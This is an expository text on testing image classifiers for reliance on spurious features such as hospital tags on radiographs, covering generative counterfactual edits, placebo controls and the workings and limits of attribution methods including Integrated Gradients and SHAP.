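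One cause lies in a standard technique for making edits stronger. A diffusion model, the type of generator that most current image editors use, starts from noise and removes it in many small steps. At each step the network predicts the noise once with the list of requested attributes, written ε(c), and once without any list, ε(∅). Classifier-free guidance exaggerates the difference between the two by a weight w:

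ε = ε(∅) + w · (ε(c) − ε(∅)).

The weight applies to the whole list. Suppose the list reads "male, no effusion" and the engineer changes only the sex. A weight of 3 strengthens both the new sex and "no effusion", which should stay as it was. Xia, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) call this attribute amplification in *Factored Classifier-Free Guidance*. To fix it, they give each group of attributes its own weight. If sex and effusion each contribute 0.1 to the difference at some pixel (an invented figure), a single weight of 3 turns both into 0.3. With weights of 3 and 1, sex contributes 0.3 and effusion stays at 0.1.

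Separate weights reduced unwanted changes in experiments on photographs and medical images, but the method can protect only features that someone has recorded and sorted into groups. In *Counterfactual Stress Testing for Image Classification Models*, Stammel, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) warn of a related problem with their own editor, where changing a patient's recorded sex may also introduce differences related to anatomy or to how hospitals took the images.

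Engineers also have to decide which other features to hold fixed when they change one. According to *Causal-Adapter* (2026), text-prompted editors often change unrelated attributes by accident, whereas a causal editor should deliberately change the related ones. For example, making a face older or male may also change its beard or hairline. These related changes help show how a different person would have looked. But an engineer testing whether a model relies on one feature usually wants that feature's direct effect, so she has to hold the beard fixed.

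Two quick checks catch some of these failures. The engineer can ask the editor to change nothing (a null edit), or to change the view and then change it back (a there-and-back edit). In both cases, the result should match the original. Xing and colleagues measured a visual difference of 0.017 for null edits and 0.116 for there-and-back edits of the view, where 0 means identical. The round trip lost much more detail. However, an editor that always enlarges the heart when it changes the view and shrinks it when it changes the view back would pass both checks.

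The engineer therefore also needs a person or an automatic judge to inspect the edited images. Automatic judges disagree. When Xing and colleagues had six of them score the same edits to effusion, the share judged successful ranged from 32% to 47%. Human readers are slower but can supply a better comparison. Cooke and colleagues compared some of the rises in their model's scores for other diseases with how often radiologists had seen those diseases in the edited images, so that they did not count correct detections as model errors. For a printed tag, the simplest remedy is to edit the tag's few pixels directly, without a generator.

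### Edits that make unrealistic images

An edited image may be off-distribution, so the output may change simply because the image is unusual. One of the ResNet-50 networks lost 14 points to cutting and pasting, even with a background of the right class, which suggests how large this effect can be.

Unsuitable edits can also make a model look safer than it is. Stammel and colleagues trained pneumonia classifiers on chest X-rays from one manufacturer's scanners and tested them on another's. For one of the two manufacturers, standard edits such as blur, higher contrast and more brightness all underestimated the real fall in performance. The researchers point out that developers already apply similar edits at random during training, so a model may have learned to ignore them.

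They then used a generative editor to make the test images look as if the other manufacturer's scanner had taken them, and compared them with real radiographs from that scanner. The real and edited sets had the same share of pneumonia cases, and they also matched the real patients by age. Across 18 classifiers, the change in performance on edited images correlated at 0.93 with the change on real ones. The best simple alteration reached 0.30. For edits to recorded sex, the correlation was 0.85. In mammography it was 0.69, and the edits underestimated how much performance fell.

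Comparison with real images is the best available answer to the objection about realism, but it has limits. The editor had trained on images from both scanners, so the experiment does not show that it could imitate a scanner missing from its training data. The classifiers shared designs and test images, so there were fewer than 18 independent results. An edited set can also produce the right average performance even if many individual images are wrong, which matters to an engineer counting changed diagnoses.

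Expert inspection is weaker evidence. In the study by Cooke and colleagues, two readers judged 745 of 800 edited radiographs (93%) realistic. The set included no real radiographs, so the study can't show how often these readers would have called a real image unrealistic.

How much the objection that an edited image is unrealistic matters depends on the claim. If staff at hospital A sometimes forget the tag, a well-made copy without it looks like an ordinary radiograph from that hospital, and the objection has little force. If the model's output changes when a tag is printed across the palm, the output does depend on the tag, but the engineer would need a separate reason to think that such an image could occur in use.

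### Traces that the edit leaves behind

An edited image can look perfect and still contain traces of the editing. A painted patch is smoother than the surrounding film, and a pasted tag may have sharper edges than a printed one. Cooke and colleagues acknowledge that their edited radiographs may contain changes that human readers cannot see. A network can detect differences between machines that people cannot, as the photoacoustic images described earlier showed.

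Removing an object can also leave clues about it, such as its size. Xiao and colleagues made background-only images by covering the object with a black rectangle or a repeated strip of scenery, and larger objects needed larger rectangles. A model trained only on objects against black, which could not have learned anything about scenery, still named the right class on about 23% of these images, compared with 11% for guessing. The researchers avoided filling the gaps with a generative model because it might have added an insect to a picture of a flower.

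The main remedy is a placebo edit, which repeats the editing operation without changing the feature. In the invented test, removing the tag changed 31 predictions. The engineer can paint over an empty area of the same size in another corner of the same 1,000 radiographs. If this changes 2 predictions, the painting explains little of the effect. If it changes 28, the test provides almost no evidence about the tag. DeGrave and colleagues used placebo edits when they swapped 1,000 random patches, as did Xiao and colleagues when they pasted objects onto backgrounds of the same class.

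A placebo has to imitate the real edit closely. Xing and colleagues compared their edited views with ordinary alterations such as mirroring and colour changes. The ordinary alterations changed the classifiers' answers at about the same rate at every level of bias. This rules out a general sensitivity to altered images, but not a response to traces left by the editor, because the comparison images never passed through it. Null edits would have been a closer placebo.

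Testing edits in both directions gives further protection against misleading results. If the model relies on the tag, removing it should lower the probability of "before puberty" and adding it should raise it. There is no reason to expect a general reaction to edited pixels to change direction in this way. When DeGrave and colleagues swapped the markers on two radiographs, both images were edited in the same way, but the model's output rose for one and fell for the other.

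Retraining a model on edited images to remove a shortcut makes it harder to rule out that traces of the editing affect the test result, because the model may have learned only to handle that editor's images. Xing and colleagues therefore retrained with one version of their editor and tested with another that was trained separately. Retraining lowered the rate of changed answers for the most biased classifiers from 59% to about 12%. The two versions have the same basic design, however, so they may still leave some of the same traces.

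### Effects that another feature hides

A test may find no effect because a second feature keeps the output where it was, as when a radiograph has two tags and either is enough. An effect can also be hidden when the two features carry different information. Suppose, using invented figures, that the model is 99.9% sure a child has not reached puberty when the tag is present, and 99.5% sure without it. The probability barely changes, but the odds fall by a factor of five, from 999 to 199. On a blurred radiograph, where the model gives 50% with the tag, the same fivefold fall would lower the probability to about 17% and change the diagnosis. An engineer should therefore record log odds as well as probabilities and include difficult images in the sample.

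The effect of a feature can also depend on its surroundings. Lei You designed three tasks with computer-drawn scenes in which the object's colour had the same effect in all three against one wall. Against a different wall, the effect stayed the same in one task, disappeared in another and reversed in the third. An engineer who tested only with the original wall could not tell these cases apart. Knowing the training data would not reliably tell her how the model behaves either. In a related experiment on tabular data, some models whose training data reversed a feature's effect in a new context stopped using the feature there.

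The same study found similar gaps in photographs when it examined 72 classifiers on the background swaps of Xiao and colleagues. For some images, the swap moved the output by less than 0.02, but a different background change altered the predicted class or moved the probability of the correct class by at least 0.20. Finding no effect from one background is therefore weak evidence that backgrounds do not matter.

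The remedy is to change features jointly and in more than one setting. For the bone-age model, that means removing every tag at once, and testing the tag on sharp and blurred images and on both hospitals' scanners. Stammel and colleagues used a generative editor to change scanner and recorded sex together, and the results correlated at 0.95 with those on real images. The engineer's claim should list the combinations she tried, because a result of "no effect" applies only to those.

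## How attribution methods compute their scores

An engineer who tests features jointly has to guess which ones to combine. Attribution methods avoid the guess by scoring all n features at once, with scores φ₁, …, φₙ. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI*, observe that this leaves n unknown scores and only one prediction, so infinitely many sets of scores would fit. Each method picks one set by defining a feature's part in a prediction in its own way, and the definitions often lead to different results. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, describe a comparison of six methods on four tasks. The median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 means both rank the features identically.

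### Gradients at the input

The simplest score is the gradient. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, started from a linear model,

f(x) = w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + b,

in which the size of the weight wᵢ shows how strongly feature i affects the output. A neural network is not linear, but a linear model approximates it close to any one input. The weights of that approximation are the partial derivatives of the output, so the score is

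φᵢ = |∂f/∂xᵢ|.

The score for pixel i measures how fast the output changes when that pixel changes by a tiny amount. Backpropagation computes this score for every pixel in one backward pass through the network. In the bone-age model, high scores on the tag's pixels would mean that making them slightly brighter or darker changes the output, but they would not measure the effect of removing the tag.

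Simonyan and colleagues expected the highest-scoring pixels to lie on the object the network had recognised. They used the maps to draw boxes around objects in a 2013 competition and got 46.4% of the images wrong. The winner, whose training had included the objects' positions, got 29.9% wrong, so this was a good result for a network trained only on labels. It shows that the maps often find the object, but not that they describe what the network relies on.

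Multiplying the gradient by the feature's value gives a second score:

φᵢ = xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ.

In a linear model, gradient × input is exactly the feature's term in the sum. In a network, according to *Not Just a Black Box* (2016), it estimates how much the output would change if the input were set to zero, assuming the gradient stays constant between the input's current value and zero. That assumption can fail badly. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) gives the example of a unit that outputs zero until its input passes 10, and then outputs the excess over 10. When the input rises from 9.9 to 10.1, the output rises from 0 to 0.1, but the score jumps from 0 to 10.1.

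Gradient maps of images also tend to look grainy. SmoothGrad adds random noise to the image N times, computes a map for each noisy copy and averages the maps:

φᵢ = (1/N) · Σₖ Mᵢ(x + εₖ),

where Mᵢ is the original score and εₖ is the noise in copy k. The score describes how sensitive the output is on average in a neighbourhood of the image. *White Box Methods for Explanations of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2021) gives the usual noise level as 10–20% of the difference between the image's highest and lowest pixel values. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) explains that the noise in the gradients cancels out while the main signal remains, at the price of a slightly less local score. The original paper, *SmoothGrad* (2017), applies the same averaging to other gradient methods and reports that the maps become more visually coherent. Coherence is a weak test of accuracy, because a network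 may really respond to scattered pixels.

### Methods that alter or summarise the gradient

Most image networks contain many units that apply the function ReLU(z) = max(z, 0), which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. During an ordinary backward pass, a signal r returns through such a unit only if the unit's input z was positive. Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014), in *Striving for Simplicity*, proposed Guided Backpropagation, which also discards negative signals:

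- **Gradient:** pass r if z > 0, otherwise 0.
- **Guided Backpropagation:** pass r if z > 0 and r > 0, otherwise 0.

Springenberg and colleagues developed Guided Backpropagation to picture the image patterns that activate a particular unit, and its new rule made the pictures sharper. A score reflects the paths through the network along which a pixel increases the output. Because it is not a true gradient, as they acknowledge, it does not measure how the output responds to any change in the input. Shrikumar and colleagues note that it can also miss features that decrease the output.

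The scores can also depend on how a network computes its output. Take the function from the earlier example of a hospital that prints two tags, f(a, b) = min(a + b, 1). Two small networks compute it for all inputs that are not negative:

- **Network A:** 1 − ReLU(1 − a − b)
- **Network B:** ReLU(a + b) − ReLU(a + b − 1)

At (1, 1), Guided Backpropagation gives (0, 0) for network A, because the only signal that reaches a ReLU unit is negative. For network B it gives (1, 1), because it keeps the positive signal and discards the negative one that would have cancelled it. In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) argue that networks with the same output for every input should get the same scores, a requirement they call implementation invariance. A safety engineer also has good reason to want this, since her claim is about the network's output rather than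 its internal structure.

*Grad-CAM* (2016) works with the network's last convolutional layer instead of its pixels. This layer divides the image into a coarse grid and has many channels, each of which responds to some pattern. Let Aₖ(u, v) be the activation of channel k in grid cell (u, v). Wang and colleagues write the method in two steps:

ωₖ = average over all cells of ∂f/∂Aₖ(u, v)

map(u, v) = ReLU( Σₖ ωₖ · Aₖ(u, v) )

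Suppose two channels have weights 0.5 and −1. A cell with activations 4 and 1 scores 2 − 1 = 1. A cell with activations 1 and 2 scores 0.5 − 2 = −1.5, which the final ReLU turns into 0. The map therefore shows broad areas with patterns favouring the class and leaves blank the areas that count against it. With a 7 × 7 grid on a 224 × 224 pixel image, each cell corresponds to 32 × 32 pixels, so the map could not separate a small tag from a fingertip beside it.

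### Saturation

Every gradient score above fails on the radiograph with two tags, except one version of Guided Backpropagation, which succeeds by accident. At (1, 1) the sum a + b is 2, and the output stops rising at 1, so the gradient is (0, 0). Multiplying it by the input still gives (0, 0). SmoothGrad also fails in practice, because with noise of 0.15 on each feature, only about one noisy copy in a million has a sum below 1, where the gradient is nonzero.

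This problem is called saturation. A feature has already had its full effect, so small changes to it no longer change the output. Shrikumar and colleagues illustrate it with the same function and point out that changing one input at a time also fails. Sundararajan and colleagues show that a single feature can saturate too, using f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), which rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays level. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, although the output would be 0 if x were 0.

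Some attribution methods score features by comparing the input with a baseline, an input in which the features of interest are absent. Sundararajan and colleagues justify this by the way people assign blame, which is to imagine the cause absent and consider what would have been different. Their sensitivity requirement says that if the input and the baseline differ in one feature and produce different outputs, that feature must have a non-zero score. Gradients can violate this requirement. For the function f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), the output rises from 0 at the baseline x = 0 to 1 at the input x = 2, but the gradient at x = 2 is zero.

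Shrikumar and colleagues' DeepLIFT passes differences from the baseline back through the network in place of gradients. This deals with saturation, but Sundararajan and colleagues show that it can give different scores for two networks that compute the same function. They wanted a method that deals with saturation and also gives the same scores for such networks.

### Integrated Gradients

Integrated Gradients adds up the gradient along a straight path from the baseline x′ to the input x:

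φᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα.

The path starts at the baseline (α = 0) and ends at the input (α = 1). If the baseline is a black image, the path consists of the same radiograph at every brightness from black to normal. The score measures how much of the output's total rise along that path comes from feature i.

For the two tags, the baseline is (0, 0) and the input is (1, 1), so the point at α is (α, α) and the output there is min(2α, 1). The gradient for a is 1 while α is below 0.5 and 0 afterwards, so its integral is 0.5. Multiplying by a − a′ = 1 leaves the score of a at 0.5, and b has the same score by symmetry.

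The two scores add up to 1, which is f(1, 1) − f(0, 0). This property, called completeness, holds for any baseline:

φ₁ + … + φₙ = f(x) − f(x′).

It also gives a check on the arithmetic, because software replaces the integral with a sum over a finite number of steps. In the example, 10 equal steps give each tag a score of 0.4, for a total of 0.8 instead of 1. With 100 steps, each score is 0.49. Sundararajan and colleagues find that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the total within 5% of the exact value, and they advise developers to check it every time.

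### The choice of baseline

A different baseline can change the scores completely. Suppose the engineer chooses (0, 1), a radiograph that still has the right-hand tag. On the path from there to (1, 1), a + b never falls below 1, so the gradient is zero and both scores are 0. Completeness also requires the scores to sum to 0, because f(1, 1) − f(0, 1) = 0. The tags get nonzero scores only if the baseline lacks both.

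Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline that conveys no signal and produces an output near zero, such as a black image for object recognition. Black is a poor choice for some medical images. *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods* (Geiger, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of pressure recordings from the gullet, where low values can be a sign of disease. The factor (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) is then zero at the points that matter, so their scores are zero however strongly the model responds to them. The same would happen to a black mark on a radiograph.

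Blurred and random-noise baselines are also off-distribution, so the model's gradients near them may mean little. Using real training images as baselines and averaging the results avoids implausible endpoints, but the path between two patients' images still passes through blends of two bodies.

Geiger and colleagues propose using a generated copy of the patient's own image, with the disease removed, as the baseline for Integrated Gradients. They prove that if this copy differs from the original only in certain pixels, Integrated Gradients gives all other pixels a score of zero. On three medical data sets, these baselines produced maps that were more faithful than those from the usual baselines and agreed better with the medically relevant regions.

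This kind of baseline would hide a model's reliance on a hospital tag. The disease-free copy still has the tag, so every tag pixel has the same value in the input and the baseline and scores zero, even if the model relies only on the tag. The right baseline for detecting that reliance is a copy of the input with the tag painted out. Every pixel outside the tag then scores zero, and by completeness the tag pixels' scores add up to f(x) − f(x′), which is the result of the counterfactual input test with the sign reversed. The attribution map adds only how that effect is divided among the tag's pixels.

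### Shapley values

Shapley values come from the theory of cooperative games, where they divide a joint payoff among players. Let v(S) be the model's output when it has only the features in a set S, with the rest taken from the baseline. Add the features one at a time in some order, and record how much v changes when feature i arrives. The Shapley value is the average of that change over all n! possible orders R:

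φᵢ = (1/n!) · Σ_R [ v(S_R ∪ {i}) − v(S_R) ],

where S_R is the set of features that come before i in the order R. It measures what a feature adds on average when the order of arrival is random.

Two tags have only two orders. If a arrives first, the output rises from 0 to 1, and b then adds nothing. If b arrives first, b gets the 1 and a gets nothing. Each averages 0.5. The methods can now be compared at (1, 1), leaving out Grad-CAM, which needs a convolutional layer:

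| Procedure | Result for a | Result for b |
|---|---|---|
| Removing one tag at a time | 0 | 0 |
| Gradient | 0 | 0 |
| Gradient times input | 0 | 0 |
| SmoothGrad, noise 0.15 | about 0 | about 0 |
| Guided Backpropagation, network A | 0 | 0 |
| Guided Backpropagation, network B | 1 | 1 |
| Integrated Gradients, baseline (0, 1) | 0 | 0 |
| Integrated Gradients, baseline (0, 0) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Shapley values, baseline (0, 0) | 0.5 | 0.5 |

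This is the best case for attribution. With an empty baseline, both methods reveal a dependence that removing one tag at a time misses, and the engineer does not have to think of removing the tags together.

Integrated Gradients and Shapley values can give different scores for the same input. Sundararajan and colleagues use the example f = min(x₁, x₂) at the input (1, 3) with baseline (0, 0). On the straight path from the baseline to the input, x₁ is always the smaller number, so Integrated Gradients attributes the whole output to it, with scores (1, 0). The Shapley values are (0.5, 0.5), because the output stays at 0 until both features have changed from their baseline values to their input values. Setting x₂ to zero would lower the output from 1 to 0, so here the Shapley values agree better with a test that removes one feature at a time.

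Theorems do not settle the choice between Integrated Gradients and Shapley values. Integrated Gradients is the only single-path method that always treats interchangeable features alike, but that theorem does not cover Shapley values, which average over many paths. Sundararajan and colleagues call a preference for either result in this example "somewhat subjective". Their practical objection to Shapley values is the amount of computation. An image of 100 × 100 pixels has 10,000 features, and adding them one at a time in even a single order takes 10,000 runs of the model.

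In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced SHAP, which uses Shapley values to explain predictions. They proved that, within a broad class of methods, only Shapley values have all three of these properties: the scores add up to the prediction, an absent feature scores zero, and a feature's score never falls when the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much in every combination of features. They also reduced the computation with Kernel SHAP, which runs the model on a sample of feature sets and estimates the scores by weighted linear regression. But the theorem assumes that v, the function that assigns a value to each feature set, is already given, and does not define what it means for a model to be without a feature.

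### Conditional and interventional SHAP

A trained model usually cannot run with an input missing, so SHAP replaces the missing input with values from the data and averages the outputs. There are two ways to choose these values. Here x_S denotes the features that are present and X denotes a random example from the data.

- **Conditional:** v(S) = E[ f(X) | X_S = x_S ]. Average the output over examples that share the present features' values.
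- **Interventional:** v(S) = E[ f(x_S, X_rest) ]. Hold the present features fixed and fill in the rest from all examples, whether or not the combination makes sense.

If the features are independent of one another, the two agree. They differ sharply for copied features. In the earlier example from Janzing and colleagues, the model is f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ and the two features are always equal. If half of the examples are (0, 0) and the other half are (1, 1), the values of v at the input (1, 1) are:

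| Features present | Conditional | Interventional |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| x₁ only | 1 | 1 |
| x₂ only | 1 | 0.5 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

The difference comes from the third row. Every example with x₂ = 1 also has x₁ = 1, so the conditional average is 1. The interventional version keeps x₂ at 1 but draws x₁ from all the examples, so the average stays at 0.5.

Averaged over the two orders, the conditional scores are 0.25 for x₁ and 0.25 for x₂, and the interventional scores are 0.5 for x₁ and 0 for x₂. Each pair adds up to 0.5, the difference between this prediction and the average one, but the conditional scores assign half of that difference to x₂, which the model does not use.

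Janzing and colleagues explain why x₂ can get a nonzero Shapley value even though the model f ignores it. The theorem guarantees a value of zero only for a player who contributes nothing to the game v. Under the conditional definition, knowing x₂ raises v, so x₂ contributes to that game.

### The dispute over which version is right

Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP using the conditional version. Because that version is hard to compute, they approximated it by assuming the features are independent, which amounts to computing the interventional version. Researchers then disagreed over whether the approximation was a flaw.

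Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019) warn in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent* that assuming features are independent can produce very wrong explanations, even for a linear model. They extended Kernel SHAP to handle dependent features, and in their examples the extended method came closer to the true Shapley values, meaning the conditional ones.

Janzing and colleagues replied that the approximation was already right and that trying to improve it was a mistake. The interventional version sets one input and leaves the others as they normally are, which is how one finds what that input does to a program's output. In experiments with linear models, they compared each method's scores with wⱼ(xⱼ − E[Xⱼ]), the weight times the feature's distance from its average, and the interventional scores were closer. However, each side measured accuracy against its own definition. The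 interventional version gives this formula for a linear model by definition, so the experiments mostly confirm that the software computes what it should.

Chen and colleagues think that the choice between the interventional and conditional versions depends on the purpose. They call the interventional version "true to the model" and the conditional one "true to the data", and support this with one experiment for each. In the first, they trained a model on records from a peer-to-peer lender to predict which borrowers would default. They ranked each applicant's features by SHAP score, then set the top features to their average values one after another. The predicted odds of default fell much further with the interventional ranking, because conditional SHAP gave some credit to features that the model hardly used.

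The second experiment used real gene-activity measurements from leukaemia patients and a simulated drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. A sparse linear model tends to pick one gene from a correlated group and ignore the rest, but the conditional scores spread credit over the whole group and recovered more of the 40 genes. Training a different model that itself spreads weight over correlated genes gave a similar benefit in seconds, instead of the six hours the conditional calculation took.

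Michiels, De Vos and Suykens (2023), in *Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value*, object to the labels because conditional scores depend on the model as well as the data. They consider one function, f = X₁, in two settings. In a court, X₁ is a previous conviction and X₂ is race, and race should get a score of zero when a defendant asks whether the model uses it. In a hospital, X₁ is a high heart rate and X₂ is obesity, and a patient may reasonably want to know that losing weight could lower the risk score by lowering the heart rate.

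They therefore split each conditional score into a direct part, from setting the feature itself, and an indirect part, from what the feature reveals about the others. In the copied-feature example, x₁'s 0.25 is all direct and x₂'s 0.25 is all indirect, which shows that the model does not use x₂.

The interventional version better suits the claim that the bone-age model does not rely on a printed tag, because that claim is about the model's response to its input. Chen and colleagues also prefer it for most explanations of models. Its weakness is that calculating the value for "x₂ only" requires running the model on (0, 1), a combination that never occurs in the data. Michiels and colleagues acknowledge that others have exploited this weakness by manipulating a model's explanations to hide its biases. For example, a supplier could build a model that ignores the tag on such combinations but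 relies on it everywhere else.

Engineers should ask which version of SHAP produced their scores. Sarpong and Commey note that Kernel SHAP uses the interventional version by default, while Tree SHAP, a fast method for models made of decision trees, offers both versions.

### Whether SHAP is associational or interventional

Researchers describe SHAP both as a measure of association and as a measure of the effect of interventions. Sarpong and Commey write that most attribution methods, including all gradient methods, compute associational quantities, which become causal only under assumptions about how the data arose. Yet their survey also says that the interventional value function "corresponds to a hard intervention". Much of the disagreement disappears once one specifies what is being intervened on.

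If the intervention is on the model's input, the interventional version needs no assumptions about the world, because the software changes the input and runs the model. The plain gradient also measures the effect of a change to the input, though a tiny one, and its formula doesn't use the data distribution. The associational label fits the conditional version much better. With copied features, that version needs the model's output only on inputs that occur in the data, and x₂ gets credit only because it is correlated with x₁.

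Neither version measures the effect of an intervention on the world. For example, a SHAP score for the tag cannot predict what would happen if the child went to another hospital. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) proposes a third version that estimates a feature's total effect on the prediction, including its effects through other features. This version requires knowing which real-world features influence which others, and Michiels and colleagues point out that this is often unknown.

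An interventional SHAP score averages the effects of changes made from different starting points, so it is not the effect of any particular change, even to the model's input. On the radiograph with two tags, each tag scores 0.5, but adding or removing tags changes the output by either 0 or 1. The software runs the model on altered inputs to get these effects but reports only their average. An engineer who kept the individual results would have a set of counterfactual input tests, although the edits would be automatic replacements rather than ones she had designed to be realistic.

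## What can be inferred from an attribution score

Someone who receives only the scores, without the individual model runs behind them, has to infer how the model would respond to a change. Even when the software computes every score exactly, the model may still use a hospital tag that scores zero, and changing a tag that scores highly may not change the output.

The simplest counterexamples have one feature, x, and a baseline spread evenly between −1 and 1. With only one feature, completeness fixes the score. It must equal the output at x minus the average output over the baseline:

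φ = f(x) − E[f(X)].

SHAP gives this value, and so does Integrated Gradients averaged over the same baseline.

### A score of zero

The argument from a zero score to "the model ignores the feature" has two premises:

1. The feature's score is zero.
2. A feature that affects the output always has a non-zero score.

An attribution score of 0 does not show that a model ignores a feature. Suppose the model is f(x) = x, the input is x = 0, and the score is the output minus the average output over a set of baseline values. If that average is 0, the score is 0 − 0 = 0, yet any change in x changes the output by the same amount. The output at 0 is higher than at the baseline values below 0 and lower than at those above it, and these differences cancel.

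Integrated Gradients satisfies the sensitivity requirement, but premise 2 still fails because the requirement applies only when the input and the baseline produce different outputs. For f(x) = x² at x = 1 with the single baseline −1, both outputs are 1 and the score is 0, although changing x from 1 to 0 would lower the output to 0.

Such zeros can be common in linear models, where a feature's SHAP score is its weight times the difference between its value and its average. Suppose a risk model adds 0.05 for each year of age and the average patient is 60. Age then scores exactly zero for a 60-year-old, and would still score zero if the weight were a hundred times larger.

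A nonzero interventional SHAP score implies that the model depends on the feature. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) notes that if changing a feature never changes the output, whatever the other features are, its score is zero. Conditional SHAP doesn't guarantee this, as the example of copied features in the previous section showed.

### A high score

The argument from a high score has three premises:

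1. The feature's score is far from zero.
2. If a feature's score is not zero, some change to the feature changes the output.
3. The change the engineer has in mind is one of those changes.

For interventional SHAP, premise 2 is true because it restates the guarantee above, but premise 3 does not follow from the other two. For example, let f be 0 when x is below 0.5 and 1 otherwise. A quarter of the baseline lies above 0.5, so the average output is 0.25, and the score at x = 0 is 0 − 0.25 = −0.25. This score comes entirely from the baseline values above 0.5, and moving x anywhere from −1 to just under 0.5 does not change the output.

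The sign of a score can also mislead. *Explanation Design in Strategic Learning* (2025) uses the model x₁ − x₂² and a person with x₂ = 4. Increasing this person's x₂ always lowers the output, at an initial rate of 8 per unit. If x₂ is spread evenly between 2 and 5 in the population, the average of x₂² is 13, and the score for x₂ is 13 − 16 = −3. If it is spread evenly between 2 and 8, the average is 28 and the score is +12, though the model and the person are the same. A reader who took the positive score to mean that increasing x₂ raises the output would be wrong.

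### The impossibility theorem

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022; published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2024) proves a general result about these functions. It applies to every attribution method that has both completeness and linearity. Linearity means that if the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, then a feature's score depends only on its own function and its own baseline values.

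Interventional SHAP has both, and so does Integrated Gradients for reasonably smooth models. The proof does not cover conditional SHAP, although Bilodeau and colleagues expect a similar result there.

They treat the engineer's question as a statistical test. She wants to know how the output behaves when one feature moves by up to δ in either direction from its present value, while the other features stay fixed. She has two hypotheses, such as "the output stays constant" (the null hypothesis) and "the output rises with the feature" (the alternative). She then applies some rule that turns the attribution score into a decision, perhaps with the help of a coin. The quality of the rule has two parts:

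- **Specificity** is the probability that the rule accepts the null hypothesis when it is true, for whichever such model the rule handles worst.
- **Sensitivity** is the probability that the rule rejects the null hypothesis when the alternative is true, again for the worst such model.

A perfect rule scores 1 on both. An engineer who ignores the model and rejects the null hypothesis with probability 0.3 has a specificity of 0.7 and a sensitivity of 0.3, and any other coin also gives a total of 1. The theorem is that no rule based on the scores can do better:

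specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity.

If a rule detects a response at least 90% of the time, it also gives a false positive at least 90% of the time for some model that has no response.

The theorem requires some of the baseline to lie outside the range of changes in question, and a single training example outside that range is enough to ensure this. It also requires the class of possible models to include functions that behave in either of the two ways within the range and follow straight lines outside it. Large enough ReLU networks can represent any such function exactly. Two or three linear pieces suffice, although *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) describes the theorem as one about complex functions with many linear pieces.

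The proof constructs two models that behave differently near the input and have the same score. Here is a pair for x = 0, with the same baseline as before and changes of up to 0.5:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Output for x below −0.5 | 0 | −0.5 |
| Output for x from −0.5 to 0.5 | 0 | x |
| Output for x above 0.5 | 4(x − 0.5) | 0.5 + 4(x − 0.5) |
| Output at x = 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average output over the baseline | 0.25 | 0.25 |
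| Score at x = 0 | −0.25 | −0.25 |

Within the range, model A is constant and model B rises steadily, but both have a score of −0.25. A rule that uses only the score must therefore treat them the same way. If it rejects "constant" with probability r at that score, its specificity is at most 1 − r because of model A and its sensitivity is at most r because of model B, so the two add up to at most 1.

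If the line above 0.5 has slope s instead of 4, both models score −s/16 instead of −0.25, so a suitable s gives either model any desired score. This is possible because completeness makes the score depend on the average output over the whole baseline, including values far from the input. Linearity extends the construction to models with many features, since the other features can contribute nothing.

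### Gradients and small changes

The plain gradient is linear but not complete, and it distinguishes the two models because at x = 0 it is 0 for model A and 1 for model B. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that for small enough changes, a rule based on the gradient can separate models that respond from models that barely respond, with specificity and sensitivity both equal to 1. On the same task, rules based on SHAP or Integrated Gradients do no better than random guessing, however small the change.

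A gradient is guaranteed to approximate a model's response only for small enough input changes, and how small depends on the model. Model A's gradient correctly predicts no response to a change of 0.4, but it also predicts none to a change of 0.8, which raises the output by 1.2. To know the range over which a gradient is accurate, an engineer needs a limit on how fast it can change. Removing a printed tag is usually a large change, so the guarantee rarely covers it.

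Bilodeau and colleagues also studied average rather than worst-case performance, using a class of models too simple for their main theorem to cover. The models have the form f(x) = axⁿ − x, where a comes from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. For more than a quarter of these models, the attribution score at x = 1 had a different sign from the slope there.

The result looks worse in a worked example. Suppose n = 2 and the baseline is −0.8 or 0.8 with equal probability. The slope is positive when a is above 0.5, but the score is positive only when a is above about 2.8, so the two have opposite signs for 31% of models. Always answering "the output falls" without using the score would also be wrong for 31% of models, so the score adds almost nothing.

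### Experiments on trained networks

A theorem about all possible models does not show whether training tends to produce models with informative scores. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained small networks on eight standard data sets. Five were tables (the origin of wines, credit approval, chess endings, the location of proteins in bacteria, and the age of shellfish) and three were image collections (handwritten digits, clothing, and everyday objects). For each data set, they trained ten networks from different random starting points and drew 20 test examples.

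They made 20 copies of each example, changed the same feature to a different value in each copy, by up to 10% of its range either way, and ran the network on all of them. The outputs gave the true answers for two prediction tasks. The first was to predict whether increasing the feature raises the output more than decreasing it does. The second was to predict whether the output is sensitive to the feature, meaning that it varies more than in 80% of comparable cases.

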